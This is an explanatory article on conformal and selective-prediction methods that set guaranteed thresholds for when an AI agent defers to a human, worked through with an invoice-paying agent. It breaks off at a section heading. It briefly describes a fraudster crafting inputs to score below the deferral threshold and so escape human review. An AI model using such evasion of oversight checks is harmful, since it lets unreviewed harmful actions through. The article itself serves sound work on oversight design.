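# Coverage guarantees for deciding when an AI agent must defer to a human

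## What does it mean to guarantee that an agent defers when it should?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for people by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages, booking travel and moving money. Whoever deploys an agent must decide which actions it takes alone and when it should defer, meaning hand the decision to a human (many papers write "escalate" or "ask for help"). A company can leave that choice to the agent or write a rule of thumb, such as asking about every payment above $10,000. Selective prediction and conformal prediction, two families of statistical methods, instead set the rule using past cases whose right answers someone has checked, and they provide a mathematical limit on how often the rule will fail.

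Suppose an agent handles a company's incoming invoices. It reads each one, looks up the purchase order and the supplier's bank details, and then either pays or asks a clerk in the accounts department. Most invoices are routine, but a few are duplicates, a few show the wrong amount, and occasionally one comes from a fraudster who has changed the account number. If the agent pays one of these, the company may not get the money back. If it asks about every invoice, the company gains little from using it.

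### The parts of a deferral rule

Most of the rules in this literature share a skeleton. The agent proposes an action, say paying $4,180 to the account printed on the invoice. A program computes a score for that action, a number that estimates how risky or doubtful it is. A threshold then divides the scores:

*defer if score > threshold; otherwise act alone.*

The overseer, here the clerk, receives everything above the threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) treats the central problem as choosing a threshold that keeps errors within a limit while leaving the system as much of the work as possible.

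The score can come from almost anywhere, such as the model's stated confidence, the disagreement between several attempts at the same invoice, or a second model trained to spot fraud. An agent's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review the finished rule will require, because it doesn't show which answers are wrong, as a score must. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which the agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the kidneys were injured after a CT scan. Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy when they worked alone, 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% target for agent and human together, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%.

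A deferral rule can make two kinds of error. In a missed deferral, the agent acts alone when deferring would have prevented an error. For example, it pays the fraudster when the clerk would have spotted the new account number. In a needless deferral, the agent asks and the clerk approves exactly what it was going to do. Raising the threshold reduces needless deferrals but increases missed ones. An agent that defers on everything has no missed deferrals, so a limit on missed deferrals means little without the action rate, the share of cases the agent handles alone.

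Suppose 1,000 invoices arrive in a month and 40 are bad. The agent would pay all 40 if left alone, and the clerk catches every bad invoice the agent defers. The agent defers on 200 invoices, including 32 of the bad ones. That leaves 8 missed deferrals, 168 needless ones and an action rate of 80%. Of the 800 invoices the agent pays alone, 8 are bad, so the selective risk is 1%. But the agent also fails to defer on 8 of the 40 invoices where deferring would have helped, or 20%. Its performance looks excellent when the 8 errors are divided by all the invoices it paid alone and rather poor when they are divided by all the bad invoices, and published methods differ in which denominator they use.

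In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) look for the rule under which the agent asks as rarely as possible while the missed-deferral rate stays under a chosen level. They prove that the best such rule is again a threshold, on the probability that asking would improve the outcome. That probability depends on the overseer as much as on the agent. If the clerk knows no more than the agent does about a supplier in another country, asking gains nothing, even when the invoice is very doubtful.

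### From the reject option to conformal prediction

The idea dates to 1957, when C. K. Chow was working on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could reject a smudged digit and leave it to a human typist, though this slowed the work. Chow returned to the problem in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gives an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a version in which each rejection carries a fixed penalty, and the threshold for rejecting balances that penalty against the expected loss from a mistake.

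Chow's rule is optimal when the true probabilities are known, which they rarely are in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed badly when the estimated probabilities were far from the true ones. If an invoice agent reports 99% confidence but is right 90% of the time, the rule would let it pay far too many invoices without deferring to a human.

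The reject option has since become its own field. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) separate two reasons for rejecting a case. The first is ambiguity, as when an invoice fits two open purchase orders equally well. More training data may not help here, because the invoice itself lacks the information needed to choose between them. The second is novelty, as when an invoice has a layout and currency that were absent from the training data. A score designed to detect ambiguity can miss novelty, since a model may be confident about a case unlike any it was trained on.

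In selective prediction, the user specifies a tolerable error rate instead of the costs of an error and a rejection, which Chow's approach requires. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) argued in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that people often cannot name such costs, for example the cost of disengaging an autopilot. Their algorithm takes a trained image classifier, ranks a set of labelled pictures by the classifier's confidence, and searches for a confidence threshold at which it can certify the chosen error rate with 99.9% probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it certified 2% error while the classifier answered almost 60% of cases, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the classifier's five best guesses.

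The methods so far ignore the human's own errors. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, take them into account and call this learning to defer. Their example is a model that is bad at detecting an unpigmented kind of melanoma. The older approach, rejection learning, would send those patients to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the patients do better with the model's guess. Rejection learning is the special case of learning to defer in which deferring carries the same penalty every time, as it would with a doctor who is never wrong.

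Conformal prediction is a statistical framework that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, credit to a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues. They credit the simple version, which splits the data in two, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The method replaces a single answer with a prediction set, the list of answers it cannot rule out. For one invoice the set might hold only "pay in full", while for another it might hold "pay in full", "deduct the credit note" and "reject as a duplicate". *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies the method to language models that debate a question, turns the set into a deferral rule: the system acts when one answer remains and otherwise passes the list to a human. A lone remaining answer can still be wrong, because the guarantee holds only on average across cases.

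### What the guarantee rests on

The method chooses the threshold using a calibration set, which consists of past cases where the right answer or the harm is known. For the invoice agent, this might be 1,000 old invoices that an auditor has checked one by one. The simple split method keeps these cases separate from the data used to build the score, because the score can look more accurate on that data than it would on new cases.

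The user then chooses an error budget, α, which is the error rate they are willing to accept. A budget of 0.05 allows five errors in a hundred. Depending on the method, an error is a prediction set that lacks the right answer, a bad payment among those the agent made alone, or a missed deferral.

The guarantee depends mainly on exchangeability, which Angelopoulos and colleagues explain informally as the idea that a sequence is equally likely to appear in any order. Invoices are exchangeable if, after tomorrow's invoice is shuffled into the calibration pile with all the dates removed, nobody could pick it out better than by chance. A new invoice shuffled in with 99 old ones then has a one in a hundred chance of having the highest score, ties aside. Conformal methods set their thresholds by this kind of counting, so they require little knowledge of the model.

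For example, a company with a backlog of 3,000 invoices meets this requirement if it draws 1,000 at random for the auditor to check, sets the threshold on those, and lets the agent handle the other 2,000. The case qualifies because chance alone decides which invoices go to the auditor and which to the agent. The invoices need not be independent of one another.

Now suppose the company calibrates on spring invoices and opens a foreign branch in July. The July invoices include currencies, tax rules and suppliers that the spring ones lacked, so anyone could pick out the new invoices. The calculation behind the threshold no longer applies to them, but the agent keeps paying as before and nothing looks wrong.

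The system's own actions can also break exchangeability. In *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) study dialogues in which a human and an AI system refine an answer over several rounds. What the system shows in one round changes what the human proposes in the next, so they consider calibration in advance infeasible and adjust the thresholds during use instead. An invoice agent could face the same problem if suppliers noticed what it pays without question and changed how they bill.

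### Two meanings of "coverage"

"Coverage" has different meanings in conformal prediction and selective prediction. In conformal prediction, it is the probability that the prediction set contains a right answer. In selective prediction, Geifman and El-Yaniv, among others, use it for the share of cases that the system answers. Coverage of 60% is very poor in the conformal sense, because the sets miss the right answer four times in ten, but may be fine in the selective sense, where it means the system hands over four cases in ten. Rubi and Katz (2026)
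 always qualify the word in *Selective Prediction Intervals* because of this clash. Here, coverage always has the conformal sense, and the share of cases the agent handles alone is called the action rate.

The two quantities can move in opposite directions. Rubi and Katz studied models that predict a number and an interval around it, and tested a rule that defers when the interval is wide. Across 18 data sets, a wide interval was a fairly good sign that the predicted number was far off, but the intervals that missed the true value tended to be narrow. The rule therefore hands over many cases in which the interval contained the true value, and keeps more of the misses.

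### A guarantee and a well-tuned threshold

An engineer could choose a threshold without any theorem by trying a few dozen on 500 old invoices and keeping the one that let through 1% bad payments. That threshold may be good, but the 1% describes only those 500 invoices. The engineer picked the threshold because it did well on them, so some of its success is luck.

Geifman and El-Yaniv measured a mild case of this effect. They split about 10,000 small photographs from a standard collection in two, chose thresholds on one half and tested them on the other. With a target of 5% error, the classifier got 4.54% of the cases it answered wrong in the first half and 4.86% in the second. The certified limit, which included a margin for chance, was 4.91%. The error was higher on the second half for five of the six targets they tried, but it never exceeded the limit, so the margin was about the right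 size.

Such a guarantee bounds the error rate on new cases in advance, for any model, as long as the stated assumptions hold. A test result reports how one threshold performed on one set of cases. Chatrath and colleagues take a useful intermediate approach. They choose a rule on development cases, freeze it, and approve it only if held-out cases give statistical support for the target. Using separate cases keeps the choice of rule from biasing the test. Like the theorems, this approach still depends on the held-out cases resembling future ones.

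Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the conformal guarantee holds for any model, even one that fits the data terribly, but the prediction sets then become very large, perhaps infinite. With a deferral rule, a bad score takes up more of the clerk's time. If the score were a random number, the agent could still catch 95% of the bad invoices on average by deferring on 95% of all invoices. That rule would be valid but useless, because the guarantee covers only the error, and a high action rate also requires a good score.

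### Where an agent strains the assumptions

Much of this theory was developed for programs that classify one image or record at a time. The working conditions of an agent that pays invoices differ in four ways, each of which is a reason to doubt that the guarantee still holds.

An agent's tasks are long. Settling one invoice can take twenty steps, from reading the scan to releasing the money. A limit on the error rate of a single step guarantees much less about the whole task, because an error can occur at any of the twenty steps and an early one, such as misreading the supplier's name in step two, spoils the rest.

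Suppliers and tax rules change, and the company may replace the model behind the agent, but the calibration set stays the same.

A fraudster who can guess what the score responds to will write an invoice that scores below the threshold for deferral. The coverage guarantee assumes that new invoices are exchangeable with those used for calibration, so it doesn't hold for invoices written to avoid deferral.

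The worked example above assumed that the clerk catches every bad invoice. A real clerk who has 200 deferred invoices to review on a Friday afternoon, and has found the last 50 to be fine, may well approve the next one without opening the attachment.

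## How is a confidence score turned into a guaranteed deferral rule?

This section sets aside those four difficulties and assumes that each invoice needs a single decision, that new invoices are exchangeable with the calibration set, and that the clerk always knows the right answer. The company still needs a method for turning scores into a threshold, and its choice of method determines what it can conclude. Split conformal prediction limits how often the prediction set misses the right answer. Conformal risk control limits the average harm from what the agent does alone. Both guarantees hold on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. Stricter methods, such as Learn then Test, limit the chance that the set it actually drew produces a bad threshold.

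### Split conformal prediction

The invoice agent has to choose among three answers, say "pay in full", "deduct the credit note" and "reject as a duplicate". The model gives each answer a probability, which may be quite wrong. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) starts with a simple score for each answer, one minus the model's probability, so an answer with a low probability has a high score.

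An auditor has established the right answer for n past invoices. The rule then takes four steps:

1. For each calibration invoice, compute the score of the right answer.
2. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean "round up".
3. For a new invoice, put into the prediction set every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.
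4. If the set has exactly one member, act on it. Otherwise defer.

With n = 99 and α = 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The set then contains every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns 90% to paying in full, 7% to the credit note and 3% to a duplicate, the set contains only "pay in full", so the agent pays. If the probabilities are instead 55%, 38% and 7%, the set contains the first two answers, so the clerk decides.

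The set contains the right answer exactly when that answer's score is at or below the threshold, which here is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. Because the invoices are exchangeable, if no two scores are equal, the score of the new invoice's right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the calibration scores. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it takes one of the first 90 places, which has a chance of 90/100. In general the chance is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Ties can only raise this chance. The agent doesn't need to know the right answer, because it keeps every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

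The n + 1 in the formula accounts for the new case, which is ranked along with the n calibration cases. With 100 calibration invoices, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, just under the 90% target. The formula gives the 91st instead, which raises coverage to 90.1%. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

The proof does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Suppose a worse model often assigns a tiny probability to the right answer. Its 90th smallest score might be 0.98, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 2%. Coverage is still 90%, but most sets contain two or three answers, so the clerk sees nearly every invoice.

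### Acting when one answer remains

Under the one-member rule, the agent acts wrongly without asking a human only when the one answer in the set is wrong. In that case the set has missed the right answer, which happens for at most a fraction α of all invoices. The coverage guarantee therefore also limits how often the agent acts wrongly on its own. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses the guarantee this way for robots that plan with a language model.

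The agent often makes fewer mistakes on its own than α allows. A set of two wrong answers counts toward α because it omits the right one, but the agent defers, so the clerk can still fix the mistake. A company that sets α at 10% may therefore find that the agent makes the wrong payment alone in, say, 4% of cases, but only the 10% limit is guaranteed.

A set can also be empty. If the threshold is 0.40, an answer needs a probability of at least 60% to be included, so an invoice whose possible answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% gets an empty set. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, explain that the meaning of an empty set depends on the score. When the score is one minus the probability, an empty set usually means that the case is very ambiguous, so they defer it. Other scores add up the probabilities from the most likely answer down to the one being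 scored. With those scores, an empty set usually means that the model is extremely confident, so Bary et al. accept its answer. The limit on wrong actions holds either way, because an empty set already counts as a miss.

Raising the error budget α normally shrinks the sets and lets the agent do more alone. With the simple score, though, increases past some point mostly turn one-member sets into empty ones, and deferrals go up again. A very small α puts nearly every answer into every set.

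When the agent defers, the set gives the human a shortlist of answers. Bary and colleagues use this shortlist to choose which human to ask, picking the one who has been best at telling those answers apart. For example, a clerk with a mediocre overall record may be excellent at telling duplicates from part-deliveries.

### Conformal risk control

Often the company has one proposed payment and one risk score, and it cares about letting few harmful payments go out rather than whether a list contains the right answer. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the conformal argument to this kind of problem. The method works with any loss that has a known maximum and never grows as the rule becomes more cautious.

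For the invoice agent, let the loss be 1 if a payment is harmful and the agent makes it alone, and 0 otherwise. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, define the loss in the same way for an agent that operates a phone. For each possible threshold, count the harmful calibration payments that would have gone through. Then choose the largest threshold for which

(harmful calibration payments let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

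With 999 checked invoices and a budget of 1%, the numerator can be at most 10, so at most 9 harmful invoices in the calibration set may pass. The company sorts the harmful invoices by score and sets the threshold just below the tenth-lowest score. The agent also defers on any harmless invoice with exactly that tenth score.

The same counting argument applies when the new invoice is pooled with the 999 calibration invoices. The agent pays a harmful new invoice only if it scores below the tenth-lowest-scoring harmful calibration invoice, which would make it one of the ten lowest-scoring harmful invoices in the pool. By exchangeability, the new invoice is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being one of those ten is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This 1% is a share of all incoming invoices, including those the agent defers.

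When losses differ in size, the general formula replaces the "+ 1" with B, the largest possible loss from one case. Suppose the agent may not pay more than $10,000 on an invoice, so B is $10,000, and the company accepts an average loss of $50 per invoice. With 999 calibration invoices and one new invoice, the total allowed loss is $50 × 1,000 = $50,000. Subtracting B for the new invoice leaves $40,000, the most that the threshold may let through in calibration losses.

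The proof for this version compares two thresholds. If the company also knew the new invoice's loss, it could choose the largest threshold that keeps the average loss over all 1,000 invoices within budget. This hypothetical threshold depends only on the pool, so it is the same whichever invoice is the new one. The new invoice's expected loss under it is therefore the pool average, which is within budget. The real threshold is calculated using the worst possible loss for the new invoice, so it is at least as cautious. A more cautious threshold never increases the loss, so the real rule's expected loss is also within budget. With a loss of 1 for a missed right answer and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces exactly to split conformal prediction.

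Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, where the loss is the share of the growth that the model fails to mark. With 1,000 calibration images and a budget of 10%, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

The reserve for the new case can be larger than necessary, especially when the calibration set is small. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) calculate how much of the budget the rule would leave unused for each possible new case, then use that amount to choose a less cautious setting. They tested this on a program that labels images more or less specifically, with 50 calibration points and a budget of 15%. The average loss rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the average prediction set shrank from 10.77 labels to 8.92. The method would improve the invoice rule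 less, because that rule already uses its full 1% whenever the pool contains at least ten harmful invoices.

The requirement that caution never increases the loss rules out a natural target, the selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases the agent handles itself. Suppose a strict threshold lets the agent pay 100 invoices, 2 of them bad, while a looser one lets it pay 400, 4 of them bad. Moving to the strict threshold raises the error rate among payments from 1% to 2%, even though the agent makes fewer bad payments. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when caution can increase the loss, the basic method's expected loss may be arbitrarily close to the maximum. One repair is to assign each case the worst loss it would suffer at the current threshold or any stricter one. This is valid, but useful only if the original loss came close to meeting the requirement. Two newer papers,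 *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), seek guarantees without the requirement.

### What a poor score costs

The budget of 9 harmful payments is the same for every score, so the quality of the score affects only the clerk's workload. Suppose 40 of the 999 calibration invoices are harmful. A perfect score would rank all 40 above the 959 good ones. The threshold could then admit every good invoice and 9 harmful ones, and the agent would handle 968 of the 999 alone.

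A random score scatters the 40 harmful invoices evenly through the ranking. The tenth harmful invoice falls, on average, at about place 244, so the agent handles only about 243 invoices and defers the other 756 to a human. It would make harmful payments at the same 1% rate as with the perfect score.

### No budget below 1/(n + 1)

Because of the "+ 1" in the formula, the left side is still 1/(n + 1) when a threshold lets through no harmful calibration payments. For any smaller budget, no threshold qualifies and the agent must defer on everything. In split conformal prediction, the same budget makes k equal to n + 1. With 99 scores, for example, there is no hundredth smallest score, so the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains every answer.

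The floor follows from the problem itself, so a cleverer method would not remove it. Bai and Ramdas prove that a deterministic rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases is valid for all exchangeable data only if it meets one condition. For every pool of n + 1 cases, the average loss must be within budget when each case in turn is treated as the new one and the rest as calibration cases.

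Suppose that, after n harmless payments, a rule would let the agent make a certain harmful payment without deferring. If that payment is shuffled together with the n harmless ones, it comes last with probability 1/(n + 1), and the agent then makes it. The expected harm is therefore at least 1/(n + 1), so a rule with a smaller harm budget has to defer on every payment that might conceivably be harmful.

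Assuming the cases are also independent helps only a little. If each payment is harmful with probability 1/(n + 1), the chance of seeing n harmless payments and then a harmful one is still about 0.37/(n + 1).

The floor is easy to meet for everyday errors, since 99 checked invoices are enough for a budget of 1%, but it is hard to meet for rare disasters. If the company wants fewer than one catastrophic payment in a million, it needs at least 999,999 past payments that somebody has checked for catastrophic errors, and the threshold must not let through any catastrophic ones. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a day would take almost three years to produce that many cases, and in that time the suppliers, the fraudsters and probably the agent itself would change.

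The number of checked invoices needed grows with the size of the possible harm, as it does with its rarity. When losses are measured in dollars, the lowest average loss that can be guaranteed is B/(n + 1), where B is the largest possible loss on one invoice and n is the number of checked invoices. If a single payment could lose $5 million and the company tolerates an average loss of $1 per invoice, it needs about 5 million checked invoices with no losses among them. If losses have no upper limit, no number of checked invoices can provide the guarantee.

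The crude rule from the beginning, asking a human about every payment above $10,000, is therefore useful. It needs no calibration, and it lowers B to $10,000, which is small enough for the statistical method to work. It is sensible to forbid the agent from taking catastrophic actions alone and to calibrate a threshold for the rest.

### A guarantee for the calibration set you have

The guarantees so far average over both which invoice arrives next and which invoices were sent to the auditor. If the auditor happened to receive an easy batch, the threshold is too loose for every later invoice for as long as the company keeps it.

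For split conformal prediction with independent cases, the size of this effect can be calculated with a formula that Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vladimir Vovk. True coverage varies from one calibration set to another, following a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where n is the number of calibration cases and l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With n = 99 and α = 10%, coverage averages 90%, but it falls below 90% for about 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 6%. With 1,000 calibration cases, it typically lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider that number sufficient for most purposes.

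The invoice rule with 9 permitted harmful payments has the same weakness. Its rate of harmful payments averages 1% across calibration sets, but for roughly 7% of those sets the true rate is above 1.5%.

A high-probability guarantee deals with this by adding a second number, δ, the chance of an unlucky calibration set that the user will accept. It has the form

P(true error rate of the chosen rule ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

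where the probability refers to the draw of the calibration set. With δ = 5%, at most one company in twenty that follows the procedure ends up with a rule that breaks its budget.

The basic tool is an exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which describes the number of errors in m independent cases. Fix a threshold in advance, and suppose the agent would have acted alone on m calibration cases and made r errors. If its true error rate were b, the chance of seeing r errors or fewer would be

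Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to j = r,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. Find the b for which this chance equals δ. Any higher error rate would make a result this good too unlikely, so b is the upper limit.

With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. At δ = 5%, certifying an error rate below 1% takes 299 payments without an error. In the monthly example from the last section, the agent paid 800 invoices alone and 8 were bad. The observed rate was 1%, but the limit is about 1.8%, because an agent with a true rate of 1.8% would make 8 or fewer bad payments in about one month out of twenty. To certify 1% from 800 payments, the company could have at most 3 bad ones.

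A 95% guarantee therefore leaves the agent less autonomy. On the 999 invoices, conformal risk control with a 1% budget lets 9 harmful payments through. A 95% guarantee on the same rate allows only 4, so the threshold has to be lower and the clerk gets more work. The guarantee also raises the minimum number of checked cases a company needs, which the table gives for when no harmful cases get through.

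| Error budget α | Limit on the expected rate | Limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million |

These binomial limits assume independent cases drawn from one distribution, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

### Trying many thresholds

The calculation above is valid for one threshold fixed in advance, but nobody knows beforehand which threshold is best. If the company tests 100 candidates at δ = 5% and, among those that pass, keeps the one that lets the agent act most often, there are up to 100 chances for a bad threshold to pass by luck.

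Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to limit the number of thresholds they test. The search starts in the middle of the range, then moves to a looser threshold if the binomial limit meets the target and a stricter one if it doesn't. With 5,000 labelled pictures, it takes 13 steps. Each step is allowed a δ/13 chance of falsely approving a threshold, so the chance of any false approval is at most δ. With a 1% error target, their classifier answered 78.6% of the held-out pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong.

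Some of the published limits look too low, though. The 4.91% limit from the last section, for a target of 5%, was calculated from roughly 4,800 answered calibration pictures. For the same number of errors, at the stated confidence of 99.9% spread over 13 steps, the binomial formula gives about 5.8%. The error on the held-out pictures is below both figures, so the experiment still supports the method. But certifying 5% would have required a threshold that left more pictures unanswered.

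If the error rate can only rise as the threshold rises, there is no need to divide δ among the thresholds. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) computes an upper limit on the error rate at every threshold, then moves from the most cautious threshold towards looser ones for as long as the limit stays within budget. The search can end at a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if it accepts the first such threshold, which requires the limit there to be below the true error rate. The chance of this is at most δ, however many thresholds there are.

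*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea without requiring the error rate to rise steadily. For each candidate threshold, the method assumes that the error rate is above α and certifies the threshold only if results at least as good as those observed would then have a probability of at most δ. The user fixes the order of the tests before looking at the calibration data and stops at the first failure. As before, a threshold with an error rate above α can be certified only if the first such threshold in the list passes its test. The user may then pick any certified threshold, such as the one with the highest action rate.

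The test counts errors only among the calibration cases that the agent would have handled alone and applies the binomial formula to those cases. It can therefore guarantee the selective risk, which basic conformal risk control can't.

The company should start testing at a threshold that it expects to admit at least 299 invoices, and preferably many more. The most cautious threshold may admit too few. If only 50 invoices score below it, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is 5.8%, even if all 50 payments were correct. With a 1% budget, the first test fails, the procedure stops, and the agent must defer every invoice. In their test on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped every threshold that fewer than 25 calibration pictures passed, which was enough for their much looser target of 15%.

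The procedure can also break the error limits about as often as its guarantee permits. In another of their image experiments, a variant of it did so in 10% of the random splits when δ was 10%. A user who finds that too often has to choose a smaller δ.

The choice of bound makes a large difference. In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, Basu (2026) compared nine kinds of bound for a personal assistant that reuses a stored response when it is confident about what the user wants and otherwise passes the request to a larger language model. The risk was the share of all requests that the assistant answered alone and got wrong. On 1,102 requests, with this risk limited to 10%, a common method that divides δ among all the thresholds let the assistant handle 73.8% of requests alone. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order raised this to 94.0% with the same classifier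 and limit.

On a small calibration set, a loose bound can make a guarantee impossible. Another of Basu's data sets had only 134 calibration requests. Even if the assistant had made no errors on them, the first method, with 100 candidate thresholds and 90% confidence, could certify only that the error rate was at most 16%. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order with the same inequality lowers that limit to 9.3%, and replacing the inequality with the exact binomial calculation lowers it to 1.7%.

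## Which errors does the guarantee limit, and which can it hide?

Suppose the invoice agent's prediction sets have 95% coverage, so they miss the right answer for about 50 of 1,000 invoices. The agent acts alone whenever a set has one member, which happens for 400 of the invoices. All 50 misses could be among those 400, in which case 12.5% of the agent's unsupervised decisions would be wrong. The guarantee would still hold, because it applies to all 1,000 invoices together, including the 600 that went to the clerk.

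### Errors gather where the agent acts alone

Misses tend to fall on the one-member sets. A set that contains every possible answer can't miss, so invoices with large sets account for few of the errors the guarantee allows, and most of those errors can fall on invoices with small sets.

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows that coverage can hold even when many of the selected cases are wrong. In its example, a model searched for molecules active against an HIV target, and only about 3% were. Each prediction set contained either "active" alone or both "active" and "inactive", and a molecule was selected if its set was "active" alone. Coverage was almost exactly as promised, but at 90% coverage about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive, and even at 99% coverage more than 35% were. At the 90% level, about nine sets in ten contained both answers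 and so could not be wrong, which meant that all the errors fell on the few selected molecules, the ones researchers would have gone on to test.

The result is this bad because active molecules are rare. An agent that pays ordinary invoices without asking would do much better, since most invoices should be paid. An agent that blocks suspected fraudsters without asking would do about as badly as the drug model, since fraudsters are also rare.

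Jin and Candès's remedy gives each new case a p-value, which is small when the evidence for the wanted outcome is strong. It then selects the cases with p-values below a cutoff computed from the whole batch. This limits the expected share of errors among the selected cases to a chosen level, and on the molecules the share was almost exactly that level. An invoice agent could apply the method to each day's invoices, with "safe to pay" as the wanted outcome.

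*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) keeps the prediction sets but changes the calibration cases. For a new invoice that the agent has picked to handle alone, the method computes a threshold from only the old invoices that the agent would also have picked in its place. The resulting set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α among the picked invoices. But some of these sets may have two members. If the agent then defers on those invoices and acts on the rest, it has made a second selection, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Learn then Test avoids this problem because it limits the selective risk directly.

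### Four error rates

The invoice company has at least four error rates to choose from. The table shows each one for the month described earlier. In that month, 40 of 1,000 invoices were bad, and the agent deferred on 200 invoices and paid 8 of the bad ones without deferring.

| Target | What it measures | In the monthly example | Method that limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Probability that the prediction set contains a right answer | Depends on the sets | Split conformal prediction |
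| Executed-harm rate | Probability that an action is harmful and the agent takes it alone | 8 / 1,000 = 0.8% | Conformal risk control |
| Selective risk | Probability of harm, given that the agent acts alone | 8 / 800 = 1% | Learn then Test |
| Missed-deferral rate | Probability that the agent acts alone, given that deferring would have helped | 8 / 40 = 20% | The online method of Kiyani and colleagues |

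If the clerk would catch every harmful action, simple multiplication connects the last three:

executed-harm rate = action rate × selective risk = share of proposed actions that are harmful × missed-deferral rate.

The executed-harm rate is the action rate multiplied by the selective risk, which is the share of the agent's own actions that are harmful. In the example, the executed-harm rate is 0.8% whether the agent acts alone in 80% of cases with a selective risk of 1% or in 20% of cases with a selective risk of 4%. A limit on the executed-harm rate therefore constrains selective risk less when the agent acts alone less often. With a limit of 1% and an action rate of 20%, up to 5% of the agent's own actions can be harmful.

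The rarer harm is, the less the limit restricts missed deferrals. If only 0.5% of the proposed payments are harmful, an agent that never defers already meets a 1% limit, even though every harmful payment goes through. Conformal risk control would correctly accept never deferring as a valid rule.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) report a real case of this in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*. Three language models debated multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and their final answers were wrong about 8% of the time. With a 15% budget for wrong answers given without human input, conformal risk control let the system answer every question itself, and it got 8.4% wrong.

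The company can avoid this by setting the budget relative to the harm it starts with. To stop 90% of the harm when 0.5% of payments are harmful, it needs an executed-harm budget of 0.05%, and the 1/(n + 1) floor then requires at least 1,999 checked invoices. It could also calibrate on harmful invoices alone, which limits the share of harmful payments that the agent makes without asking. A 10% limit needs only nine harmful invoices, but the auditor would have to check about 1,800 invoices to find them, which saves little work. However, this limit stays just as strict if harmful payments become rarer.

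Kiyani and colleagues' missed-deferral rate leaves out some harm. For tasks with a checkable answer, they count asking as helpful only if the agent would be wrong alone and right after asking. A bad payment that the clerk would also have approved is not a missed deferral, so a company with a careless clerk can lose a lot of money despite a low missed-deferral rate. The rate is also hard to observe, because the agent has to ask before anyone learns whether asking would have helped. Their method therefore sometimes asks at random about cases it would otherwise handle alone.

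### The calibration set you happen to have

A guarantee on any of these rates can hold on average over calibration sets or, with high probability, for the one the company has drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that split conformal prediction can provide the second kind of guarantee by using a slightly smaller α, chosen from the Beta distribution that describes how coverage varies across calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration invoices and a 90% target, the company would take the 916th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 901st. Coverage is then at least 90% for 95% of calibration sets, and about 91.5% on average. This second kind of guarantee requires independent cases, because exchangeability alone doesn't ensure that a large calibration set resembles the cases it represents.

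Full conformal prediction, another version of the method, saves data by using the same cases to fit the model and to calibrate it. Its guarantee is an average over data sets, so it can hide total failure on some of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, at α = 10%, the prediction sets never contain the right answer for nearly one in ten large data sets, yet coverage over all data sets is still 90%. The score is contrived, but it shows that the method can't in general guarantee coverage for the data set in hand.

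### Why no useful guarantee covers every single case

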